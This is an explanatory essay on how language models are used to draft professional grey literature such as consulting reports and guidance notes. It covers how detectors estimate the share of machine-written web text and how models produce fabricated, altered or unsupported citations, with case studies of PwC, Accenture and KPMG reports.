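# AI-generated professional grey literature and the contamination of AI training data

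## What professional grey literature is, and why its citations matter

Grey literature is writing that organisations issue themselves, outside commercial publishing and without journal peer review. It includes government reports, white papers, guidance notes, technical manuals and working papers. Professional guidance is the part that tells practitioners what to do or what the evidence shows. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft some of these documents, and some drafts cite studies or court cases that do not exist. In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report on Australia's welfare system. The report contained three fabricated citations and an invented quotation from a judge, according to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*.

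Such errors embarrass the firm that issues the report, but the larger worry is that other writers may copy a false reference into their own work, and that AI developers may collect the report as training material for later models. This is usually called contamination, meaning the presence of machine-written or false text in a body of text that people treat as a human or reliable record.

### Definitions and examples

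Librarians coined the term "grey literature" because they had trouble collecting the material. The standard definition dates from a 1997 conference in Luxembourg and covers whatever is "produced on all levels of government, academics, business and industry" in print or electronic form but "not controlled by commercial publishers". A 2004 conference in New York added that publishing is not the producing body's main activity. Schöpfel (2011), in *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature*, surveyed 108 people, most of them information specialists. More than 60% still found the wording useful, but only 11% thought it needed no revision. Nearly everything on the web counts as non-commercial publishing, even tweets and raw data, so Schöpfel proposed further conditions, including that a document be good enough for a library to want to keep it.

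Savić's *Rethinking the Role of Grey Literature in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) revised the definition differently, to cover any "recorded, referable and sustainable" data or information that is useful now or may become so later, and that reaches the public without traditional peer review. Savić, then at the International Atomic Energy Agency, wanted a definition that would still hold when machines as well as people produce documents, and applied it to machine-written documents in *Challenges in Evaluating the Quality and Credibility of AI-Generated Grey Literature* (2025). A definition that requires quality would exclude a machine-written report full of invented references, and so exclude the problem itself. It is more useful to define grey literature as work issued without a commercial publisher or journal peer review, and to assess its quality separately.

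In law, grey literature includes the briefings that firms send clients when a statute changes and the practice notes that bar associations post for members. In medicine, it includes hospital protocols and reports from health charities and think tanks. CPFT's *Grey Literature*, a library page for staff of an English health service trust, refers them to the free publications of the King's Fund, the Nuffield Trust and the Health Foundation. Auditors use accountancy firms' manuals and bulletins on how to apply new standards. Engineers use manufacturers' application notes and technical reports. The National Library of Technology's *Grey literature definition*, a Czech reference page, lists both trade literature and technical reports among its document types.

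### Why practitioners use it

The best numbers come from Australia. For *Where Is the Evidence?*, Lawrence, Houghton and colleagues (2014) surveyed 943 people who used information for public policy and practice. Respondents estimated that grey literature made up at least 60% of what they consulted, and a quarter put it above 80%. Eighty per cent said that losing access to it would severely affect their work. Among those who gave a reason in written comments, 18% called it a unique source on topics they could not find elsewhere, and 9% said that academic journals did not deal with the same issues. Smaller groups mentioned that it was free or the most up to date. Heavy users are probably over-represented, because respondents volunteered and the researchers advertised the survey through a newsletter about policy documents. Few respondents were practising lawyers, doctors or auditors.

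*Using Grey Literature in the Human Services* (Hughes, Tilbury and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 43 workers in child protection, disability and aged care. The workers said that journals were hard to access, and that reports were easier to digest and were the only source of some culturally relevant knowledge. Their reliance on grey literature had little to do with indifference to evidence. A social worker without a university login reads what is available, often someone else's summary of research the social worker cannot open.

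### What stands in for peer review

Without journal peer review, readers look for other signs of quality, first of all the issuer's name. Schöpfel quotes an earlier conference paper on prestigious organisations "whose names are a guarantee for quality". In the Australian survey, 66% of users considered trust in the source when choosing documents, though more considered topic (98%) and online availability (93%).

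Some organisations do have their grey literature reviewed. Of the 144 producing organisations that Lawrence and colleagues surveyed, 55% said they often or always had their material peer reviewed, and 60% used internal review or an advisory group. But readers may be unable to tell, because many documents don't list their reviewers, and some lack even an author or a date.

The other sign is the reference list. Librarians who teach people to judge grey literature often use the *AACODS Checklist* (2010) by Jess Tyndall of Flinders University, which covers authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. References count under three of these headings. Tyndall tells readers to look for a detailed reference list "in all cases" under authority, authoritative and documented references under accuracy, and key contemporary material in the bibliography under date. These tests were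 sensible when a long, current reference list took its author weeks of reading, but a language model can produce one in seconds. Tyndall also tells readers of secondary material, such as policy briefs, to go back to the original and see whether the account is accurate. This could catch the problem, but it takes far longer than checking that a bibliography exists.

### What a citation asserts

Citations let a reader trace a claim to its evidence. A writer who cites a source asserts that the source exists, that it says what the writer claims, and that it still holds.

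Existence is the easiest of these to test. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses citations to measure false machine output because software can check whether a cited work exists, and it applies this test to 111 million references in scientific papers. A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist, while an altered citation refers to a real work but gets the title, author, date or address wrong. The test is harder to apply to grey literature because its documents move. About half of the Australian users ran into a dead link at least weekly, and only 26% of producers had any plan to prevent them. A dead link to a real report looks much the same as an invented link. Proving that a work does not exist also takes effort. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Scientific American that librarians waste time hunting for records that do not exist,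 and the library estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email.

A source can exist without saying what the writer claims. This matters especially to lawyers. Verma (2026) explains in *Is this Citation on Point?* that a legal citation represents that the authority supports the claim, and that American professional rules oblige lawyers to verify this before they file. Verma reproduces an example from a court filing that correctly cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributes to it a quotation that appears nowhere in the opinion. Searching a database of case names would not reveal this kind of error, which is called an unsupported citation. In Slaw's *Hallucinated References, Government Reports, and Managing Your Citations*, a law librarian discussing a government report with invented references noted that checking whether a source exists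 is slow, and checking whether it says what the report claims takes even longer.

The third assertion can become false after the writer has finished. A correct reference becomes a stale citation when a court overrules the decision, a journal retracts the study, or an agency replaces the guideline. American lawyers can check for this with a citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a case. The University of Cincinnati's *Understanding KeyCite and Shepard's Symbols on Westlaw and Lexis* explains the flags and symbols that the two main services use to warn that a case may no longer be good law. Guidance notes and white papers have no general equivalent, and an agency can replace a file on its website without notifying anyone who cited the old version.

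### How a language model produces a reference

A language model generates text one fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every fragment that could come next, given the text so far. The software then picks one of the likelier fragments, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts real text well.

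The first and largest stage of that training uses a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text collected mostly from the web. Developers copy pages in bulk, remove duplicates and spam, and apply filters meant to keep the better writing. Nobody reads the whole corpus, and the finished model has no catalogue of the works in the corpus, only tendencies learned from them. It will usually reproduce a famous judgment that appeared thousands of times correctly, but it may blend an obscure report with others.

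References have a regular form, which makes them easy to imitate. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* explains that a model generates text resembling its training data rather than finding information as a search engine does. When asked for a source, it can therefore supply an author, title, journal and page numbers that fit together but refer to no real work.

Many current systems use retrieval, which means they run a search and add the passages they find to the model's input before it answers. This gives the model real documents to cite, but it also makes the answer depend on whatever the search finds. For example, Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar cannot match a reference to any document, it creates a bare entry from the bibliography in which the reference appeared. A work that nobody wrote then gets a record, and later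 a citation count. *New sources of inaccuracy* describes a Google AI system that treated an April Fool's joke as fact.

A false document on the web can mislead a retrieval system the week it appears, and stops doing so once its publisher takes it down or the search engine drops it. If the document enters a pretraining corpus, it has no effect there until someone trains a model on that corpus. What the model learns from it then stays in the model's parameters until developers retrain or edit the model.

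### The argument in five premises

*The Invisible Ripple Effect* (Haber, 2026) is the closest published statement of this worry for the professions. Haber, a law professor at the University of Haifa, argues that AI errors enter professional life through individuals, gain legitimacy as institutions reuse them, and spread until nobody can tell them from knowledge. Haber reports that a search of American federal decisions from 1980 to 2022 found no court that had sanctioned a lawyer under the relevant rule for citing nonexistent cases, whereas a public database listed 979 court cases worldwide involving AI fabrications by 1 March 2026. These are all fabrications that somebody caught, but the thesis concerns errors that go unnoticed. Haber concedes in a footnote that this makes the effect difficult to prove, and argues that the absence of known examples does not show that there are none. That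 is fair, but it leaves the thesis as a whole hard to test.

*The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from geoscientists, carries the worry on to AI itself: repeated citation is not replication, and unreliable material spreads further when people reuse it in literature reviews or in training models. Put together and broken into steps that evidence can bear on, the argument runs:

1. A growing share of professional guidance is machine-written.
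2. It carries false or stale citations more often than the writing it replaces.
3. Professionals and other writers rely on it without checking.
4. It enters pretraining corpora, and filters do not remove it.
5. Models trained on it become worse, either in general or on particular facts.

Damage to future models by this route requires all five premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are statistically independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Harm to clients, patients and the public requires only the first three, and a model can repeat a false reference from a document it retrieves even if no developer ever trains on that document.

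Each premise can also be false while the others are true. For example, a model may have done little more than polish the text. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of model-assisted writing, but that assistance could range from correcting grammar to drafting the whole text, and the estimate covers journal articles, not guidance.

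Machine-written guidance might be common and still no worse than earlier guidance, because people have always miscopied references and misread sources. A count of errors proves little without a baseline, and the count itself can be wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no digital object. The second version corrects that report, explaining that software that reads PDF files loses spaces, and an identifier broken in this way looks like an invented one.

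Readers may check a report's references. Lawyers, doctors and auditors have a reason to, because they need a licence and can face discipline for careless work. They may also use a report without relying on the sentence that has the false reference.

Some professional grey literature never enters AI training data because it is never posted online. In the Australian survey, three-quarters of producers had kept at least some of their research from the public in the previous year. Filters might remove the bad documents that do go online, but a polished report with a long bibliography is close to what quality filters are designed to keep.

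A model could train on all of this with little harm if correct statements of the same fact far outnumber the false one. *The Human Guarantee* notes that repeated training on generated data can degrade performance "under particular conditions", an effect known as model collapse. A model could avoid that general decline entirely and still learn a specific error from a handful of documents, such as that a withdrawn guideline is in force.

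## How much professional writing is now produced by machines

The first of the five premises is that machines write a growing share of professional guidance. "Machine-written" can mean several things, and news reports often don't distinguish between them. A person may publish a model's response to a short prompt, write a draft and ask a model to edit it, or write all of the text and have a model produce only the reference list. A document may also be wrong, with invented figures or false references, whoever wrote it.

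Most of the evidence on how much professional writing machines now produce covers only part of the question. Text detectors and word-frequency counts detect both machine writing and machine editing, but usually can't distinguish between them. Searches for false references find machine-made bibliographies along with ordinary human mistakes.

Conference papers with fabricated references often do not look machine-written. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, searched the published papers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, for references to works that do not exist. Only about half of the papers with such references also looked machine-written or heavily machine-assisted, according to Fortune (2026). The instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* on the consultancy EY Canada explains that many researchers who submitted conference papers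 used AI mainly to generate and format their references, so the text scored low for machine writing. Authors can also introduce fabricated references unintentionally. Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder whose post appears in Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026), warned that asking a model to fix LaTeX, the typesetting code many scientists use, can produce fabricated citations.

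### How text detectors work

The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, reports that the first detector of machine-written text came out in January 2023 and that companies now offer dozens.

A supervised classifier is a language model that developers train further on labelled examples to classify new text as human-written, machine-edited or machine-written. The detection company Pangram released an open one, built on a small model from Meta.

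The other way uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each successive fragment of a text. Machine-written text consists largely of fragments with high probability, so it has low perplexity, the standard measure of how improbable a text is under a given model. Perplexity alone is misleading because a model given an unusual prompt produces unusual text, which can have high perplexity. A detector called Binoculars therefore uses two models. It divides the perplexity of the text under one model by the perplexity, under that same model, of the other model's predictions at each point in the text. A low ratio means that the text is about as predictable as machine output on that subject would be.

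Both methods have trouble with formal professional prose. Statutory definitions, disclaimers and standard clauses are highly predictable to language models, even when a person wrote them, because the models have trained on thousands of copies. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that Binoculars wrongly flagged more human text than Pangram's open classifier did on .gov and .edu sites, but less on .com sites. The classifier's false alarms clustered within particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

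The two detectors disagree more about text that people wrote together with a model. Among essays and scientific texts written this way, the classifier flagged 94.2% and Binoculars flagged 34.1%. If a solicitor drafts a client briefing and a model polishes it, the classifier will probably count the briefing as machine text and Binoculars probably will not.

A detector's errors matter most when somebody uses its score to judge a single document. In October 2026 the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put their winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. Researchers who study millions of documents, however, can estimate how often a detector errs and correct for it.

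### Machine text on the web

Visokay and colleagues made this kind of correction on pages from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly scans the public web and publishes the results. AI developers filter these scans to build pretraining corpora. The researchers used all 71 scans from January 2019 to August 2026. They drew up to 20,000 domains (website names such as example.org) from each scan, in six groups based on how central the domains were, meaning how many well-linked sites link to them. They included all of the roughly 900 most central domains, because a simple random sample would have missed most of them, and then picked pages at random within each domain. This gave 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They then weighted the results to represent all such pages in each scan.

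The correction starts from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a share p of pages is machine-written, that the detector flags a proportion s of those pages, and that it wrongly flags a proportion f of the human ones. The share of all pages that it flags is then

F = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and so

p = (F − f) / (s − f).

The estimate depends heavily on the detector's false-alarm rate. In round numbers, for a detector that catches 72% of machine-written pages and flags 25% of all pages, the true machine-written share is about 24% if it wrongly flags 10% of human-written pages, but about 30% if it wrongly flags only 5%.

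To measure f, Visokay and colleagues ran the detectors on the 30 scans made before 2022, when the web held almost no machine-written text, and counted every flag as a mistake. They had set the open classifier's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of the human text in a test collection. On pages from the early scans, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those mixing English with another language. Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, flagged only two of 20,100 pages from these scans, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open classifier had flagged, which confirmed that those flags were mistakes. Anyone who relies on a detector's stated error rate when checking company reports runs the same risk of underestimating false flags, without a set of old pages to reveal the mistake.

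To estimate s, the share of machine-written texts a detector catches, the researchers used collections of text whose origin they knew. On one large English collection, the classifier caught 72% of the machine-written texts and Binoculars 73%. On non-English texts, the classifier caught only 36%, and Binoculars did so badly that the researchers did not use it for those pages. Their full model lets the error rates vary with language, page length, type of site and position in the web's network of links, and carries the uncertainty through to the final figures.

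An estimated 24% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 32.8% among pages only in English and 17.0% among pages with no English. The non-English figure is less certain because the test texts came from 2023 models and covered only some of the languages. If the classifier catches more than 36% of machine text in the untested languages, the corrected share is too high. The overall figure is probably too low, because the two detectors tend to miss some of the same machine-written pages.

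The type of site makes a large difference. Visokay and colleagues also recalculated the shares as if every type had the same mix of languages, page lengths and link positions:

| Type of site | Share of pages, August 2026 | Share with the same mix of pages |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 26.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 7.5% |

The recalculated .edu and .gov figures rely on the model's predictions for kinds of page that are rare on those sites, but the gap is too large for the mix of pages to explain. The .gov share is also rising, from 2.5% in early 2024. The share of machine text is 11.6% in the most central group of sites and 27.5% in the least central. The two least central groups, which include dog-walking services and roofing contractors, account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in machine text since 2021.

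Consultancies and law firms mostly publish on .com sites, professional bodies and health charities often on .org, and American agencies on .gov. (British and Australian government pages fall in a residual group because .gov belongs to the United States.) The table does not show what share of professional guidance is machine-written, because a .com page is far more likely to be a shop's product description than a law firm's bulletin. The study also counts only pages served as text, so it leaves out PDF files, which include many of the longest and most cited professional documents.

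### Press releases, complaints and job postings

The best-known estimates for particular kinds of professional writing come from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper analysed about 687,000 complaints to an American consumer finance regulator, 537,000 corporate press releases, 304 million job postings and 16,000 United Nations press releases, dated from January 2022 to September 2024.

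The researchers estimate the machine-written share of a whole collection from its word frequencies, without classifying individual documents. They measure how often each word occurs in documents written before ChatGPT came out, then have a language model write documents of the same kind and measure its word frequencies too. They treat the current collection as a blend of the two and find the proportions that make its words most likely. For example, if a word occurs in 1% of the older human documents, 11% of the machine ones and 3% of today's, a blend with one-fifth machine text would explain the change, because (3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 20%. The full estimate combines many words, so no single word can distort it much.

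Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or substantially modified about 18% of the text in consumer complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases and just under 10% in small firms' job postings. Use rose quickly after ChatGPT's release, then levelled off during 2024. They suggested that either adoption had reached its limit or newer models wrote in ways their method could no longer detect.

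The later web data favour the second explanation, or at least count against a permanent ceiling, since growth on the web was nearly twice as fast after January 2025. The comparison is loose, however, because web pages accumulate, so the total number of machine-written pages can keep growing while their share of new pages stays the same. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the marketing firm Graphite that looked only at newly published English articles and found their machine-written share roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026.

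In formal prose, boilerplate that appears in both the old and the new documents can trigger a detector every time, but it has little effect on an estimate based on word frequencies. However, the word-frequency method assumes that human writers' vocabulary has stayed the same since the baseline, and professional vocabulary changes for reasons unrelated to AI. When a regulator issues a new accounting standard, its terms appear in thousands of documents within months. People may also pick up words that they read in machine-written text. Because the machine-written sample comes from particular models and prompts, the method can miss text from a firm that makes its model follow a house style. It also cannot distinguish text that a model wrote from text that a model edited, because the model inserts the same characteristic words in both cases.

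AI use seems less common in newspapers than in press releases. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, published in summer 2025, which found signs of AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. Such audits depend on AI detectors, so this figure is not directly comparable with estimates based on word frequency.

None of these counts covers practice notes, hospital protocols or audit bulletins separately. Press releases are the closest category they include, because organisations issue them without outside review, but they are short and promotional, and nobody has to sign them off as professional advice. A firm might let a model draft its announcements but not its guidance, or it might see more to gain from automating a forty-page guide than a one-page announcement. The measurements so far do not show which is more common.

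### GPTZero's search of consulting reports

Most of what is known about AI use in consulting reports comes from GPTZero. The company built an automated pipeline that finds public reports by the big firms and runs their references through its Hallucination Check software, which searches the web and academic databases for each cited work. Staff then check by hand any reference the software cannot verify. GPTZero calls a reference a "vibe citation" if it is fabricated or altered in a way that models often produce and people seldom do, such as by merging two real titles or inventing a co-author. It excludes misspellings, dead links and missing page numbers.

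GPTZero claims in the PwC instalment of *Chasing the Hallucinations*, which covers the accountancy and consulting firm's reports, that its Hallucination Check catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. It concedes that the tool's rate of false alarms is higher, because it flags anything it cannot find online. Consulting reports are hard to check this way because many abbreviate their references so heavily that a genuine source can be difficult to trace.

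GPTZero has a commercial interest in the results. It sells both Hallucination Check and a text detector, and it ends its investigations by inviting readers to try the software. It also writes that the investigations "have proven the accuracy" of its tools. A list of confirmed cases cannot establish this, because it does not show how many false references the software missed or how many genuine ones it flagged. Visokay and colleagues did not include GPTZero's text detector among the five they tested, so their error rates do not apply to it.

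A search for bad reports also gives a count of cases but no reliable total to divide it by. Stokel-Walker reports in *AI hallucinations appear to be creeping into consulting reports* that GPTZero had scraped more than 3,000 consulting PDFs and had so far identified six reports full of false citations. Six in 3,000 is 0.2%, but this is not the rate of bad reports, because the search was still under way, GPTZero publishes its cases one at a time, and the files were not a random sample of consulting reports. Some of the files may also date from before chatbots. Even a complete count of reports with false references would miss every machine-written report whose references are sound, and those matter just as much to the first premise.

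#### PwC Middle East

In July 2026 GPTZero published its findings on four reports that PwC Middle East had issued between 2024 and 2026. Its earlier investigations had included Deloitte, EY and KPMG, the other three "big four" accountancy firms. International Accounting Bulletin describes the PwC reports as "thought leadership" meant to help partners win consulting work. They are grey literature, but closer to marketing than to guidance for practitioners.

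The most striking report, *Transforming Governance*, promotes a PwC method called Citizen Pulse and states that Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use it. GPTZero followed the footnotes to government home pages and a software company's press release, none of which mentions Citizen Pulse. It did find that PwC Australia had run apparently unrelated surveys under that name between 2018 and 2023. GPTZero's detector put the probability that a machine wrote the report at 84% for the full text and 100% without the references and other end matter.

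Only two of the 17 references in *Transforming Governance* counted as vibe citations, and only four in all the reports together. Far more often, a real source did not support the claim it was cited for. One report cited the International Energy Agency for a figure of 13 million public charging points for electric cars in China in 2024, but the agency's own figure was 3.58 million. In the agency's later data, 13 million is the number of electric cars sold in China since 2010. Another report contained a web address ending in "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a tag that shows the link came from ChatGPT. This is good evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to find a source, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT wrote the sentence that cites it.

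GPTZero notes that the reports with more false citations also scored higher for machine writing. The company chose these four reports because their citations looked suspicious, so the same relationship may not hold in consulting reports generally.

The Financial Times confirmed the errors, according to The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026). They include false footnotes, misattributed claims and made-up sources. A journalist can confirm such errors by looking for the sources, but this doesn't show that a machine wrote the text. The public evidence for that remains GPTZero's detector and the ChatGPT link. PwC Middle East told the newspaper that it takes accuracy seriously and was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", but it did not explain how the errors got in, according to The Decoder.

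#### Accenture

The Accenture case, in November 2026, shows how hard it is to infer authorship from errors. GPTZero examined a 2025 paper on agriculture policy that Accenture's African arm produced with IE University in Spain, and two 2026 research papers that Accenture employees had posted online but that were not official company publications. It flagged 15 of the 89 citations in the agriculture paper, 7 of 102 in *ContextEcho* and 9 of 54 in *Authenticity Debt*. Tech Times UK's headline calls these "31 fake citations", but its article explains that GPTZero's definition includes real publications cited with a wrong title, date or author, and some of the 31 cited works exist.

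The Financial Times looked only at examples from the agriculture paper. It reported factual errors and citation problems, including claims that the cited sources did not support. One such claim was that predictive AI had raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%. GPTZero traced the claim to a study of cocoa growing in Africa.

Accenture told the newspaper that its review had found "human error" and "no evidence" that AI was responsible, and that it would correct and republish the paper. IE University promised to correct any confirmed errors and strengthen its safeguards. Human error is possible, since reference software and search engines also introduce mistakes into bibliographies. Toby Murray, a reviewer for a computer security conference, complained in May 2026 that colleagues were treating minor bibliographic slips as signs of AI when the cause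 was unclear. But Accenture declined to explain how it had reached its conclusion, and GPTZero acknowledges that its tools cannot determine the cause. Earlier drafts and the authors' chat histories might, but the authors and their employers have those.

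## Fabricated, altered and unsupported citations

Outsiders can check the references themselves, but not Accenture's account of how its errors arose. A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist, an altered one gets a real work's details wrong, and an unsupported one correctly cites a real work for a claim it does not contain.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that Osei and Lindqvist published "Night Staffing and Falls in Rural Hospitals" in the *Journal of Ward Practice* in 2019, and reported that falls dropped by 12% in hospitals that added a nurse to the night shift. A guidance note on staffing might then contain any of these errors:

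| Failure | What the guidance note prints | What a checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Lindqvist and Marsh, "Night Staffing and Medication Errors in Rural Hospitals", *Journal of Ward Practice*, 2021 | No such article, in that journal or anywhere else |
| Altered | Osei and Lindstrom, "The Effect of Night Nurses on Patient Falls", 2020 | The 2019 article, with a different title, co-author and year |
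| Unsupported | The correct reference, after the claim that an extra night nurse reduces deaths | An article that measured falls and not deaths |

One reference can have two of these faults. An altered reference may also lead to an article that does not support the claim. Correcting the title and date would then still leave the claim unsupported.

### How to test for each failure

Software checks whether a cited work exists by searching bibliographic databases for its title and measuring how closely the nearest result matches. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and accepts a reference if the similarity is above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows for a difference of a word or two in a long title. In its tests, 0.4% of references from real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of references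 generated by language models.

If database searches don't find a cited work, a person has to check for it manually. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, open the journal volume or conference proceedings and check what is printed on the cited pages. Consultancy reports and web pages have no such volume to check, so a failed search often can't establish whether a piece of grey literature exists.

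Checking a reference's details means comparing each part with the record of the real work. Automated checks often don't separate this from checking whether the work exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) scores each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counts 80 or more as a confirmed match. A reference with the right title and year therefore passes even if every author is wrong. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, because they were looking for works that nobody can trace.

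To test whether a citation supports a claim, someone has to open the cited work, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Neither Naser nor Xu and colleagues attempt this. The comparison often requires knowledge of the subject, for example to see that a study of falls is not evidence about deaths.

### How a language model generates them

Suppose a hospital manager asks a model without search access for a study showing that extra night nurses prevent falls. The model generates a surname common in nursing references, then a likely co-author, a year, a title that fits the request, and a journal that publishes such work. Each part depends on the parts before it, so the citation is coherent even if no such study exists. Xu and colleagues describe the same process in machine learning, where "Vaswani" is a very likely surname and NeurIPS a very likely conference, and a model can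 combine the two with the field's vocabulary to cite a paper that nobody wrote.

Small errors add up across the parts of a reference. If a reference has five parts with independent errors, and the model gets each part right 99% of the time, as it may for a famous work, the whole reference is right about 95% of the time. At 80% per part, it is right only about a third of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, since a wrong author makes a wrong title more likely, but the calculation shows why references to obscure works fail much more often. Naser cites a test by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

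References that a model assembles this way also vary between attempts. Naser ran the same prompts three times. References that a model gave in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in at least two.

Naser also asked the models the same topical questions without requesting references, and found no formal references in any of the 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that asking for citations leads the models to produce false ones. People who write professional reports will still ask for references, because their documents need them.

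Retrieval adds extracts from web pages, with their titles and addresses, to the model's input. Some systems may copy each page's title and address into the reference list unchanged. If the model generates the list as text instead, it can introduce errors.

The model may paraphrase a title, just as it paraphrases the rest of the page. If the input contains extracts from several pages, it may link the organisation named on one page to a product described on another. It may also misrepresent a source to fit the request. If a consultant asks for hospitals that use a certain technology and the search finds only a hospital that has bought something similar, the model may describe that purchase in the words of the request. The page is real and the reference may be correct, but the claim comes from the consultant's question rather than the page.

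AI systems can fabricate web addresses in the same way. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, suggest that systems which search in many steps combine patterns from the addresses they have retrieved into plausible new ones. The researchers could not confirm this because the companies do not publish how their systems work.

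### Rates in controlled tests

Naser traces this kind of test to Walters and Wilder (2023), who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete, write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. Of these, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated.

Naser tested ten newer models from six developers, without retrieval, by asking for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedical research and AI. The models returned 69,557 references, and Naser searched three databases for each one. The share without a confirmed match, which Naser calls the "hallucination rate", ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

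Most of these references were probably altered, not fabricated. Of those without a confirmed match, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79 points, just under the cut-off. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references from this band, and it identified 71 as real works. Counting the whole band as real lowers the range to 9.3–23.8% and the average over all the references from 42% to 17%. Naser describes distortion as the main cause and classes only 6.0% of the unmatched references, about 2.5% of everything the models produced, as outright fabrications.

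That 2.5% is probably too low. Naser classifies references by how closely they resemble the nearest real one, and an invented title made of standard phrases will resemble some real title. A made-up paper that shares 60% of its title words with a real paper from the same year scores 56 points even if none of its authors are correct, and Naser would class it as a corrupted version of the real paper.

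The unmatched share was 26.6% in AI and 50.1% in structural engineering, where most journals charge for access and less of the literature is on the open web. It was also about 19 percentage points higher when prompts asked for "recent and influential" work than when they asked for "seminal and foundational" work, and all ten models showed a gap in this direction. Professional guidance often needs recent, specialised sources, which models reproduce worst.

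Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. Of the 331,809 references that their software could read, 50.3% were invalid. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. They checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and agreed with the software on 392. Of the references dated 2025, 98.75% were invalid. Letting the models search online and reason step by step did not consistently reduce the errors.

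Two models appear in both studies. DeepSeek V3.1 failed on 28.9% of references in Naser's test and 14.2% in the test by Xu and colleagues, while Llama 4 Maverick failed on 33.5% and 45.8% respectively. Auditors and editors therefore can't look up a single hallucination rate for a model, because the rate depends on the subject, the wording of the request and the matching rule. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens when people write. The models they tested came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so current ones may do better.

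A better model might simply make different errors. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to fabricate an entire reference with any prompt they tried, but its references consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid identifiers. They expect complete fabrications to disappear as models improve. This remains uncertain, because they do not say how many attempts they made, and Xu and colleagues found 50.9% of GPT-5's references invalid.

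The study by Rao and colleagues comes closest to how consultants and analysts now work, because it tested commercial systems that search the web. The researchers gave 100 research questions to eight models that search before answering and to two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They requested every web address the systems cited and looked for the failed ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a failed address as a dead link if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not.

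Under this test, between 3.0% and 13.3% of addresses counted as hallucinated, and between 5.4% and 18.5% failed in total. The archive is incomplete, so some of the addresses counted as hallucinated may once have worked. For four of OpenAI's search models, none of the failed addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that those models generated addresses rather than copying them from search results.

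The agents had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the search models. The gap mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied 11,309 of the agents' 15,430 addresses and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the search models. At 113 addresses per answer, a typical report from Google's agent would have about 15 that never existed.

These percentages are much lower than those of Xu and colleagues, but they measure only whether a cited address loads a page, which may have nothing to do with the claim. Rao and colleagues left invented quotations and wrong bibliographic details for later study. Their work therefore provides no controlled measurement of how often a system with retrieval misrepresents the pages it finds. The best evidence on that comes from line-by-line checks of individual documents.

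### KPMG's "Total Experience"

*Total Experience: Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI* (KPMG, 2025), published in October, is the latest instalment of KPMG's annual study of customer service. Agentic AI is software that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. All 45 endnotes belong to a section of short case studies of companies in 16 countries. They give a title, a publisher or website, and a year, and usually name an organisation as author, but they include no web addresses.

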